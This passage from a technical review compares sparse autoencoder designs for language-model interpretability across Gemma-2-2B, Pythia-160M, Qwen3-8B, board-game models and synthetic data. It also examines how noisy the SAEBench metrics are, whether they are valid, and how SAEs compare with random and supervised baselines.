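For an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results favour 65k latents or more and as high an L0 as the work allows if the goal is faithful reconstruction. Yin and colleagues found that raising the L0 of a 65k TopK SAE from 80 to 640 reduced the damage to the language model's predictions by over 80%. BatchTopK is the best choice below an L0 of 100. Between 100 and 500, the leading designs perform about equally, so reconstruction alone is little reason to accept Matryoshka's longer training.

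A 65k Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of roughly 100 to 200 is a reasonable choice for finding a latent for one concept. Its low absorption makes the latent less likely to miss particular words. Ghosh and colleagues' one-latent probing scores differ little between an L0 of 80 and 160, so they give little reason to go lower, and *Sparse but Wrong* gives some reason to stay near the top of the range. A 65k ReLU SAE with an L0 above 200 is an alternative only for classifying whole passages. With any design other than Matryoshka, 16k latents are safer than 65k.

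A 65k Matryoshka SAE with an L0 near 80 is again the best-supported choice for removing a concept by deleting a few latents. In Ghosh and colleagues' results, SCR scores are better at an L0 of 80 than at 160. TPP scores are better at 160, but they are noisier. With TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU, a narrower dictionary makes it more likely that 20 latents will cover the concept. These findings don't apply to unlearning hazardous biology, where Matryoshka usually scored worst and the other rankings were unstable. A researcher would have to test several SAEs on the knowledge to be removed.

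## Results on other models and on data with known features

Most of the results so far come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. SAEBench also covers Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, where Matryoshka's advantage on spurious correlation removal (SCR) does not appear.

### Pythia-160M

In SAEBench, the reconstruction results are similar on Gemma and Pythia, but the results on SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differ substantially. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this difference to Pythia's small size. These four tests rely on the language model having a robust representation of spelling, professions and demographics, and a small model's representations are probably weaker. They did not test this explanation. They based their main conclusions on Gemma because it is closer to the models people use in practice.

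Other evidence on the explanation is mixed. In the forum post on SHIFT, a classifier identified professions with 93% accuracy even on the smaller Pythia-70M, though it could get much of this information from individual words. On SAEBench's probing tasks, Karvonen and colleagues found that classifiers were 84% accurate when they read the activations of a Pythia-1B with random weights, compared with 94% for the trained model. High accuracy therefore does not prove that a model represents a concept robustly.

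Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, at layer 6 instead of SAEBench's layer 8. The table gives the SCR scores for deleting 20 latents from SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, with each SAE's actual L0 in brackets.

| Width | Target L0 | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 80 | −0.184 (125) | 0.204 (138) | −0.187 (118) |
| 16k | 160 | −0.308 (205) | −0.119 (217) | −0.167 (194) |
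| 65k | 80 | −0.061 (268) | 0.162 (322) | −0.154 (279) |
| 65k | 160 | −0.271 (362) | 0.046 (410) | −0.386 (379) |

A negative score means the deletion lowered the classifier's accuracy. With a starting accuracy of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.95, a score of −0.386 would mean an accuracy of about 0.46, which is worse than guessing between two options. Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs both score below zero in all four settings, so nesting is not the cause. ReLU SAEs, which come last on SCR on Gemma, all have positive scores on Pythia, from 0.048 to 0.143.

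Weak concepts alone are unlikely to explain the negative scores. The JumpReLU SAEs were trained on the same language model, and one of them scored 0.204. The amount of training also matters. After 5 million tokens, six of the eight BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had positive scores, but after 500 million all eight had negative scores. The language model did not change between these two points, so its concepts cannot have become weaker.

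The SAEs are also much denser than intended. An L0 of 379 is almost half of Pythia-160M's 768 activation dimensions, whereas an L0 of 160 is only 7% of Gemma's 2,304. High density can't fully explain the negative scores either, because the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were even denser.

Another possibility is that deleting 20 latents removes too much from a small model. TPP scores support this. On Pythia, for every design except ReLU, deleting the 20 latents for a profession or product category typically lowers the accuracy of its own classifier by about 20 percentage points more than that of the other classifiers. The effect is much smaller on Gemma. If the latents chosen for gender also carry information about professions, such a strong intervention would damage both. But JumpReLU's TPP scores on Pythia are about as high as Matryoshka's, and its SCR scores are better, so this explanation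 is incomplete too. SCR scores after deleting only 5 or 10 latents would help test it.

Matryoshka does better on the other concept tests on Pythia. It has the least absorption in three of the four settings and the highest TPP score in two, though one of those leads is only 0.004. JumpReLU has the highest TPP score in the other two. On sparse probing, the three newer designs are within about 0.02 of one another in every setting. Matryoshka's advantage on Gemma therefore fails to replicate mainly on SCR, where it has one of its clearest leads on Gemma.

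### Qwen3-8B

In the same study, Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs with 65k latents on layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The available code for RAVEL and unlearning supports only Gemma models, which leaves six metrics for Qwen3-8B. Higher values are better in every column after L0, and the absorption column gives one minus the absorption score.

| Design | L0 | Loss recovered | 1 − absorption | Automated interpretability | SCR | TPP | Sparse probing |
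|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 112 | 97.7% | 0.394 | 0.870 | 0.086 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| BatchTopK | 87 | 98.9% | 0.880 | 0.866 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.669 |
| JumpReLU | 88 | 98.7% | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.206 | 0.132 | 0.672 |
| Matryoshka | 86 | 98.4% | 0.974 | 0.850 | 0.372 | 0.314 | 0.705 |
| ReLU | 216 | 98.4% | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.134 | 0.197 | 0.736 |
| BatchTopK | 174 | 99.1% | 0.871 | 0.838 | −0.012 | 0.204 | 0.646 |
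| JumpReLU | 179 | 99.1% | 0.941 | 0.823 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.624 |
| Matryoshka | 171 | 98.9% | 0.979 | 0.822 | 0.323 | 0.318 | 0.689 |

As on Gemma, Matryoshka does best on absorption, SCR and TPP at both sparsity levels but recovers slightly less of the language model's loss than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Its SCR score is 81% higher than the next best at an L0 near 80 and about twice the next best at an L0 near 160.

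The other two columns differ from the Gemma results. Matryoshka has the lowest automated interpretability score at both sparsity levels, though it trails JumpReLU by only 0.001 near an L0 of 160. On sparse probing, it beats BatchTopK and JumpReLU but trails ReLU. ReLU, which came last on TPP in the Gemma results, here beats JumpReLU on TPP at both sparsity levels and nearly ties with BatchTopK near an L0 of 160.

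Qwen3-8B is the largest of the three models, so the SCR results are consistent with Matryoshka having an advantage only in reasonably capable models. But three models are too few to establish a trend with size. They also differ in their training data, and the SAEs come from different relative depths. Across the three models, Matryoshka can be compared with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU in ten settings. It has the least absorption in nine, the highest TPP score in eight and the highest SCR score in six. Each setting has only one SAE per design.

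The scores cannot be compared across models, especially on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs had higher TPP scores when trained on an untrained Pythia-1B than on the trained model. They explain that classifiers start with lower accuracy on the untrained model, which changes what a drop in accuracy means. Qwen's higher TPP scores therefore do not show that its SAEs separate concepts better than Gemma's.

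### Reproducible latents

Ghosh and colleagues mainly studied how much data an SAE needs. They also compared ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on whether training on less data produces the same latents, which SAEBench does not measure. They paired each latent in an SAE trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one in the SAE trained on 500 million, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as recovered if both pairings gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

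| Language model | ReLU, 50 million tokens | BatchTopK, 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | 32% | 15% |

ReLU recovers more of its latents on all three models (28% versus 2% on Gemma with 5 million tokens). In every case, most latents still changed substantially with more data, even though reconstruction was already close to its final level. A researcher who bases an explanation on one latent therefore has reason to check that it appears in a second SAE.

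ReLU's advantage may be partly an artefact of dead latents. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. Latents that died early in both runs would then still point in nearly the same directions and count as recovered. ReLU SAEs tend to have more dead latents, and they have no auxiliary loss to keep training those latents. Counting only live latents, or using different starting weights, would remove this problem. The paper gives no such figures for JumpReLU or Matryoshka SAEs.

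### Board games

The true features of a language model are unknown, but a model trained only on chess or Othello games has to track a board whose state is known exactly. The paper that introduced P-annealing used such models to define two measures of SAE quality. Coverage measures how well latents match a set of predefined board properties, and board reconstruction measures how accurately the full position can be recovered from the latents.

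In an appendix, Bussmann and colleagues report no significant difference on these tests between Matryoshka SAEs and ReLU, P-annealing, gated and TopK SAEs. Up to an L0 of about 150, where every design had its best results, Matryoshka performed comparably on both measures. Above that, it did slightly worse than the others. The researchers suggest that the chess model's size may partly explain the decline. Its activation has only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is 29% of that.

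The result is weak evidence against the general claim that nesting finds better features. The tests also did not separate ReLU from the newer designs at low L0, so they may be too insensitive to detect real differences. The type of feature may matter too, because the contents of 64 squares form a mostly flat list, and a design that helps with hierarchies would have little to improve.

### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

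Artificial data can include a hierarchy of features while every true feature is still known. Most earlier experiments with such data used a few dozen features at most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench with 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions, so the features must overlap. Their result for Matryoshka is notable because Chanin also led the work on feature hedging, the main objection to nested training.

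Each artificial activation is made in several steps:

1. The generator draws a random number for every feature, with weak correlations between them. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by how common the feature should be. The most common feature has a target rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
2. Each firing feature gets a strength, which averages between 4 and 5 depending on the feature.
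3. The generator switches off any child feature whose parent is inactive. If several children of the same parent are active, it keeps one at random. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength, adds the results together and adds a constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active at a time. The features are meant to overlap by a realistic amount. Each feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate would also be the average for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A much smaller set of features can have the same overlap because overlap depends strongly on the number of dimensions and only weakly on the number of features.

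The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have too few latents to cover every feature. The researchers trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs on 200 million samples each, testing L0 values from 15 to 45 with five random seeds per setting. For most designs, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the charts, which is a major advantage over tests on language models.

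### Two measures of a correct latent

The first measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert d_j \cdot t_i \rvert$$

$L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and the unit vectors $d_j$ and $t_i$ are the decoder direction of latent $j$ and the true direction of its partner feature. A perfect score is 1. In practice, the lowest score is above zero because even a random direction has a similarity of roughly 0.15 with the closest of 16,384 features.

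The other metric, F1, measures how closely a latent's firing matches the presence of a feature. The evaluation matches each latent with the feature whose direction is most similar, computes the latent's F1 as a detector of that feature, and averages over all latents.

MCC and F1 detect different errors. If absorption stops a general latent from firing on half the inputs that contain its feature, but leaves its decoder direction correct, its similarity is still 1, but its recall falls to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.67. If hedging instead tilts a latent's direction by 32 degrees towards a child feature, as in the earlier example of female names and "Lily", its similarity falls to 0.85. The latent still fires on exactly the right inputs, so its F1 is 1. A design that leads on both measures has therefore probably not reduced one of these errors just by increasing the other.

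### The ranking on synthetic data

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. They did less well at the lowest L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were almost identical on F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25, and very close on MCC and reconstruction. This agrees with the small and inconsistent gaps between them on Gemma.

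The researchers tuned JumpReLU's settings for the new data and trained Matryoshka SAEs with a per-prefix auxiliary loss that SAEBench's versions lack. The ranking therefore compares well-tuned versions of the designs, and part of Matryoshka's lead, especially at low L0, may come from the auxiliary loss.

Even the best SAE did much worse than supervised classifiers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the average F1 was 0.974. A logistic regression applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and a trained BatchTopK or JumpReLU latent fires by the same kind of rule. An encoder of this form could therefore detect the features almost perfectly, but training without labels does not find the right weights.

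Some of the shortfall comes from hedging, because the SAEs have room for only a quarter of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem to solve, since it also affects real SAEs. Raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision, and no value of L0 gave a near-perfect F1.

### Matching pursuit and misleading reconstruction

Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but had poor MCC and F1 scores. These SAEs have no separate encoder. They choose the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on what is left until they have chosen $k$ latents. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, which is not possible with the single-pass encoders of the other designs.

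To find out why this flexibility did not help, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the same features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. More overlap raised the share of variance that the matching pursuit SAE explained, even as its MCC and F1 fell, whereas it lowered that share for every other design. The matching pursuit SAE was using chance overlaps between directions to fit the data without learning the underlying features.

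On data with known features, the design with the lowest reconstruction error was among the worst at finding those features. On real activations, we can't tell whether a lower error comes from better features or from fitting the overlaps. SAEBench does not include this design, but the result is a reason to give less weight to SAEBench's reconstruction ranking.

### When firing strengths vary widely

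Matryoshka still led when the researchers changed the strength and complexity of the correlations and how often features fire. The ranking changed when they made firing strengths much more variable, raising the standard deviation to as much as 10. In the main data, a feature's firing strength averages 4 to 5, with a standard deviation that is usually below 1.

This improved MCC for every design and lowered F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that occasional very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. The definition of firing may also contribute to the lower F1. The generator replaces negative strengths with zero, so at a standard deviation of 10, about a third of firings have zero strength. These still count as firings under the paper's definition, although no SAE could detect them.

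When feature strengths varied widely, the ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best MCC of any design. The researchers do not know why. Nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in a real language model. If they vary this widely, the ReLU SAEs may learn more accurate directions than their other results suggest, though their latents would still fire at the wrong times.

### Does the hierarchy favour Matryoshka?

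Nesting is designed for hierarchical features, which make up two thirds of the features in SynthSAEBench. These 10,880 features form 128 separate trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The generator appears to fill the trees with the most common features first, and an SAE with 4,096 latents gains little from learning the rare features outside them. Hierarchical features therefore probably make up an even larger share of the features that affect the scores.

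The Matryoshka SAEs also fit these trees unusually well. Their prefixes contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the top three levels of the trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features. Because the prefixes are cumulative, only the first matches exactly, with just enough latents for the root features. A researcher training an SAE on a language model has no way to choose prefixes that match the model's hierarchy so closely.

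Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a deeper hierarchy, with two children per feature and up to six levels below each root. The ranking stayed the same at an L0 of 25. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK were in the middle, and ReLU did poorly on every measure. This shows that the result does not depend on one tree shape. But the test kept 128 roots, and the deeper trees contain 16,256 features, or 99% of the total, so the data became more hierarchical. Testing whether Matryoshka's lead depends on hierarchy would require removing the trees altogether, which the published software allows.

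There is some reason to expect Matryoshka to do less well on data without a feature hierarchy. Such data has no general features for short prefixes to protect, but those prefixes would still be prone to hedging. The chess results are consistent with this, since Matryoshka has no advantage there. However, Matryoshka leads on absorption, SCR and TPP on both Gemma and Qwen, even though nobody designed their features to form a hierarchy. Language probably contains enough general and specific concepts for nesting to help, even if Matryoshka's advantage on SynthSAEBench is larger than it would be on less orderly data.

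The synthetic features may also be simpler than those in a language model, because each is a single fixed direction, while some real concepts may need several dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement. A design that fails under these favorable conditions is unlikely to work on a language model, but passing does not guarantee that it will.

### The combination used in Gemma Scope 2

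Google's public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs combine Matryoshka training with JumpReLU. The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench, SynthSAEBench and Ghosh and colleagues' study all use BatchTopK, so none of these comparisons directly tests the design that many researchers will download.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK nearly tied on synthetic data, which suggests that replacing one with the other may make little difference. The Pythia results support this less, because JumpReLU had a higher SCR score than BatchTopK in all four settings, and its score was positive in three of them. Comparing JumpReLU and BatchTopK versions of nested SAEs on the same activations would show whether the choice matters for them.

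## Whether the differences exceed noise and reflect real quality

Nearly every comparison so far uses one SAE per design and setting and scores it once, so some of the differences in score could come from randomness in training or scoring. Even a difference that would recur in repeated runs may not reflect quality, if the metric measures something other than how well the latents match the language model's features. Chanin examined both problems in a May 2026 audit of SAEBench.

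The audit covers automated interpretability, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, with reconstruction scores as a reference. It also covers sae-probes, a later addition to SAEBench that tests concept detection on 113 datasets, compared with five in the original sparse probing test. Chanin left out absorption and also unlearning, which needs chat models.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin took a public Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran each evaluation on it five times with different random seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in its scores is noise from changing the seed. Karvonen and colleagues had required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic. Fixing the seed meets that requirement by making repeated runs agree, but the scores still depend just as much on which seed was chosen.

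The size of the noise determines how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single score across seeds. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known exactly, 95% of chance differences would fall within $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$. Chanin had only an estimate, $s$, from five runs, and so used the wider cutoff of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, 2.78:

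$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The table compares this threshold with the gaps between Ghosh and colleagues' 65k SAEs on the same layer. Their SCR and TPP scores are for deleting 20 latents, so the thresholds in those two rows come from applying Chanin's formula to the noise at 20 latents.

| Metric | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Matryoshka minus BatchTopK, L0 near 80 / 160 | JumpReLU minus BatchTopK, L0 near 80 / 160 |
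|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.009 | 0.035 | +0.051 / +0.032 | −0.013 / −0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.001 | 0.004 | +0.023 / +0.005 | −0.002 / +0.011 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.004 | 0.016 | −0.011 / +0.025 | −0.018 / −0.037 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.008 | 0.031 | – | – |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.008 | 0.031 | +0.172 / +0.150 | −0.006 / +0.029 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.016 | 0.063 | +0.072 / +0.091 | +0.003 / −0.007 |
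| TPP, 50 latents | 0.021 | 0.083 | – | – |

Eight of the ten gaps between Matryoshka and BatchTopK exceed the threshold, and the SCR gaps are about five times the threshold. Seven of the ten gaps between JumpReLU and BatchTopK do not exceed it. The clearest exception is automated interpretability, where BatchTopK is ahead in both comparisons.

These thresholds are approximate. With only five runs, the true value of $\sigma$ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The noise also differs between SAEs. On a 16k Gemma Scope SAE, RAVEL's standard deviation was 0.003, which raises the threshold to about 0.012. BatchTopK's leads over Matryoshka on RAVEL at that width, 0.013 and 0.009, are therefore borderline.

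RAVEL's final score has low noise, but the cause and isolation scores it averages each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02. The average can be that much steadier only if one score rises when the other falls. A gain in the cause score alone may therefore reflect only a different balance between the two.

Scoring each SAE several times and averaging would lower the thresholds. By Chanin's formula, three scorings reduce the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3, and five reduce it to about 1.5. (The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.) But rescoring cannot remove the variation between training runs, since two SAEs of the same design differ if they start from different random weights.

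### Scores that fall during training

An SAE's scores should generally improve as it trains. To check this, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on the same layer of Gemma, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100. Each trained on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as in SAEBench, and Chanin scored 28 checkpoints.

Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's final score all rose during training. With 500 deletions, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs, so a barely trained SAE scored better than a finished one. SAEBench's main results use 20 deletions, where TPP hardly changed. SCR at 20 deletions fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens in the two BatchTopK SAEs, but rose by 0.008 in the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50. SAEBench stops training at 500 million tokens. If these trends continued to 1.5 billion, Matryoshka's SCR lead at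 an L0 of 50 would grow by about 0.07, mostly because BatchTopK's score would fall.

Chanin treats a falling score as a fault in the metric, but BatchTopK's SCR score may fall because the SAE itself gets worse. Absorption increases with training, so a BatchTopK SAE may become less able to keep a concept in a few latents. This explanation is weaker at 500 deletions, where Matryoshka's scores also fell despite its low absorption.

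Chanin also measured how clearly each metric separates the four SAEs, by dividing the spread between their average scores by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for one-latent sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR with 20 or fewer deletions had ratios of 3.5 to 3.9, higher than two of the metrics Chanin recommends, so noise is not the main objection to SCR at those settings.

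### Small differences between similar SAEs

For a second, finer comparison, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many random prefix lengths, from one to four, were drawn at each training step. Each version was trained with three different seeds, so differences between versions could be compared with variation between seeds.

On many metrics, the training seed accounted for more of the variance in scores than the version did. For one-latent sparse probing, the seed accounted for 71% and the version for 5%. For SCR with 20 deletions, the seed accounted for 68% and the version for 15%. The version accounted for more than 20% on only seven of the 34 scores: four basic measures such as squared error, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL.

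On both one-latent sparse probing and TPP with 20 deletions, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. That alone proves little, and the variance shares are better evidence, because picking winners at random among the four versions would give three different ones 38% of the time on a given metric. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU may differ from one another by more than these four versions do, but with a single training run of each, we can't tell whether a small advantage comes from the method or the seed.

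The choice of metric also matters more when SAEs are similar. Chanin compared how different metrics ranked the SAEs, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between metrics was 0.44 across the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but 0.08 across the four Matryoshka versions alone. For those four, the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and with ten was −0.4.

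Even the average of 0.44 may overstate the agreement between metrics, because it includes several settings of the same metric and the SAEs in that set differed in L0 as well as design. Still, Matryoshka's five first places in SAEBench are stronger evidence than five wins among near-identical SAEs would be.

### Scores on data with known features

A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. SynthSAEBench makes it possible to check for this because its true features are known. Chanin built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP and applied them to 35 SAEs (five designs at seven L0 values each). RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so this test cannot cover them.

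The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC, which measures how closely decoder directions match the true features. The sparse probing row is for detecting single features common enough for the dictionary to learn.

| Test | Number of latents used or deleted | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |
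| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 |

Sparse probing reflects SAE quality reasonably well, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP does badly at 10 deletions and looks better with more, but its correlation with F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times, is negative at all three settings. Chanin also ran TPP on features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, where its score should be unrelated to quality. On those features, TPP's correlation with MCC was +0.42 at 10 deletions, higher than on the features the dictionary could learn.

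SCR had a fairly high correlation of +0.65 at 10 deletions, but when Chanin also scored an artificial SAE whose latents perfectly matched the 4,096 most common true features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. On three other versions of the synthetic data, with five SAEs each, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Raising the classifier's batch size from 16 to 64 also lowered the correlation from +0.79 to +0.54 in a test that included the perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones.

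Chanin does not explain why a perfect dictionary would do badly. One possible reason is that it needs very few deletions. If a single latent carries the unwanted feature, deleting ten latents also removes nine that the classifier may need, whereas in a worse dictionary all ten may carry part of the unwanted feature. This would also explain why SCR's correlation with quality turns negative as more latents are deleted. If so, the synthetic test may be harsher than the real one, because gender in a biography involves pronouns, titles and names, and even a good SAE might need many latents to represent it.

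On this evidence, Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. That would leave RAVEL as the only audited concept test that depends on the decoder, the part of the SAE that feature hedging damages. In another of the audit's experiments, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired exactly as before but added some other latent's direction to the output. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability stayed the same to within reseed noise, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, SCR from 0.208 to −0.002 and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004.

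### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

Two of Matryoshka's five first places are on SCR and TPP, where it also has its largest leads apart from absorption. The other three are on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption.

On sparse probing, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK mostly exceeds reseed noise, but the training seed can change this score a good deal. Sae-probes is the steadier test. Chanin found that it separated the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs well throughout training, but plotted the scores without giving exact figures or saying which design did better. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, which Chanin co-wrote, gives exact figures for other SAEs of the two designs. Each design was trained from five seeds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at the L0 that suited it best. The table shows average scores.

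| Width | Sae-probes, one latent: BatchTopK | Sae-probes, one latent: Matryoshka | RAVEL: BatchTopK | RAVEL: Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| 65k | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.737 |
| 131k | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.739 |
| 524k | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.743 |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka tie on sae-probes at every width. On RAVEL they tie at 16k, and BatchTopK leads by 0.005 to 0.012 at the other three widths. These averages over five training runs are better evidence than any single-run comparison, but they do not directly contradict SAEBench, which claims an advantage for Matryoshka mainly at an L0 of 40 to 200. In the five-run averages, BatchTopK did best at an L0 of 400 to 800 and Matryoshka at 200 to 400. Matryoshka may still detect concepts better when both designs have to be sparse.

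The training also differed in ways that could reduce the effect of nesting. These SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as SAEBench used, and their smallest prefix had 4,096 latents, twice as many as Bussmann and colleagues used. The researchers also whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction.

Absorption is now the strongest evidence in Matryoshka's favour. Nobody has published how much absorption scores vary between training seeds, but the large gap that Bussmann and colleagues found recurred in nearly all of Ghosh and colleagues' settings, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The synthetic results on MCC and F1 also remain credible, since they compare latents directly with the true features and vary little between training seeds.

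Matryoshka's SCR scores still deserve some weight. Its lead is much larger than the variation between random seeds and appears on both Gemma and Qwen, so the designs differ in whatever SCR measures. Low absorption could help explain the lead, because removing a general concept should require deleting fewer latents when the SAE keeps that concept in only a few. If so, SCR and absorption scores partly measure the same strength.

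### The limits of the audit

Chanin's training experiments all use one layer of one language model, and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had only one training seed each. The synthetic tests use only one way of generating data. Chanin acknowledges that a metric that passes the audit could still mislead on a real language model, because nobody knows that model's true features. Errors in running the benchmark are less likely to be a problem, since Chanin's scores on a 16k Gemma Scope SAE matched the published ones to within 0.012 on every metric checked except SCR with 500 deletions.

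Chanin also co-authored SAEBench and helped write its absorption test. The audit is therefore partly self-criticism, but it exempts the absorption test, which is now the most important metric for Matryoshka.

The other SAEBench authors do not appear to have published a reply. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues had already acknowledged that some of their metrics are relatively noisy, and they advised researchers to compare SAEs at several sparsity levels to avoid mistaking statistical noise for improvement. They also named SCR and absorption as the metrics that separate designs most clearly. Chanin rejects SCR and did not test absorption.

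### Random and supervised baselines

Even the highest-ranked SAE design may not be very useful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. One version kept its initial decoder directions throughout training, another kept its initial encoder, and the third could move its decoder directions only slightly.

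These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the language model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues describe these results as a match. The gaps of 0.03 are similar to many of the gaps between SAE designs, so if they are too small to matter, so is a 0.03 lead for one design over another.

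The baselines are only partly random, because the rest of each network still trains. Chanin tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder and a similar L0, and it did much worse than the trained SAE. It scored 0.745 on sae-probes with five latents, compared with 0.881, and 0.291 on RAVEL, compared with 0.697. Training clearly helps, but Korznikov and colleagues cast doubt on whether an SAE must learn the model's own feature directions to score highly.

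Supervised methods are a tougher comparison for SAEs when labelled examples are available. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work supplied the 113 tasks in sae-probes, trained classifiers on SAE latents under difficult conditions such as scarce data and mislabelled examples. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that these classifiers did not consistently beat ordinary ones trained on the model's activations. Newer SAE designs did not help, although they reconstruct the activations better.

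Samuel Marks, another co-author of SAEBench, argues that this result does not show that SAEs decompose activations badly, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce better classifiers. That is a fair defence of using SAEs to discover concepts nobody has labelled. But to detect a concept that someone can already label, an ordinary classifier is still the obvious thing to try first, whichever SAE design performs best.
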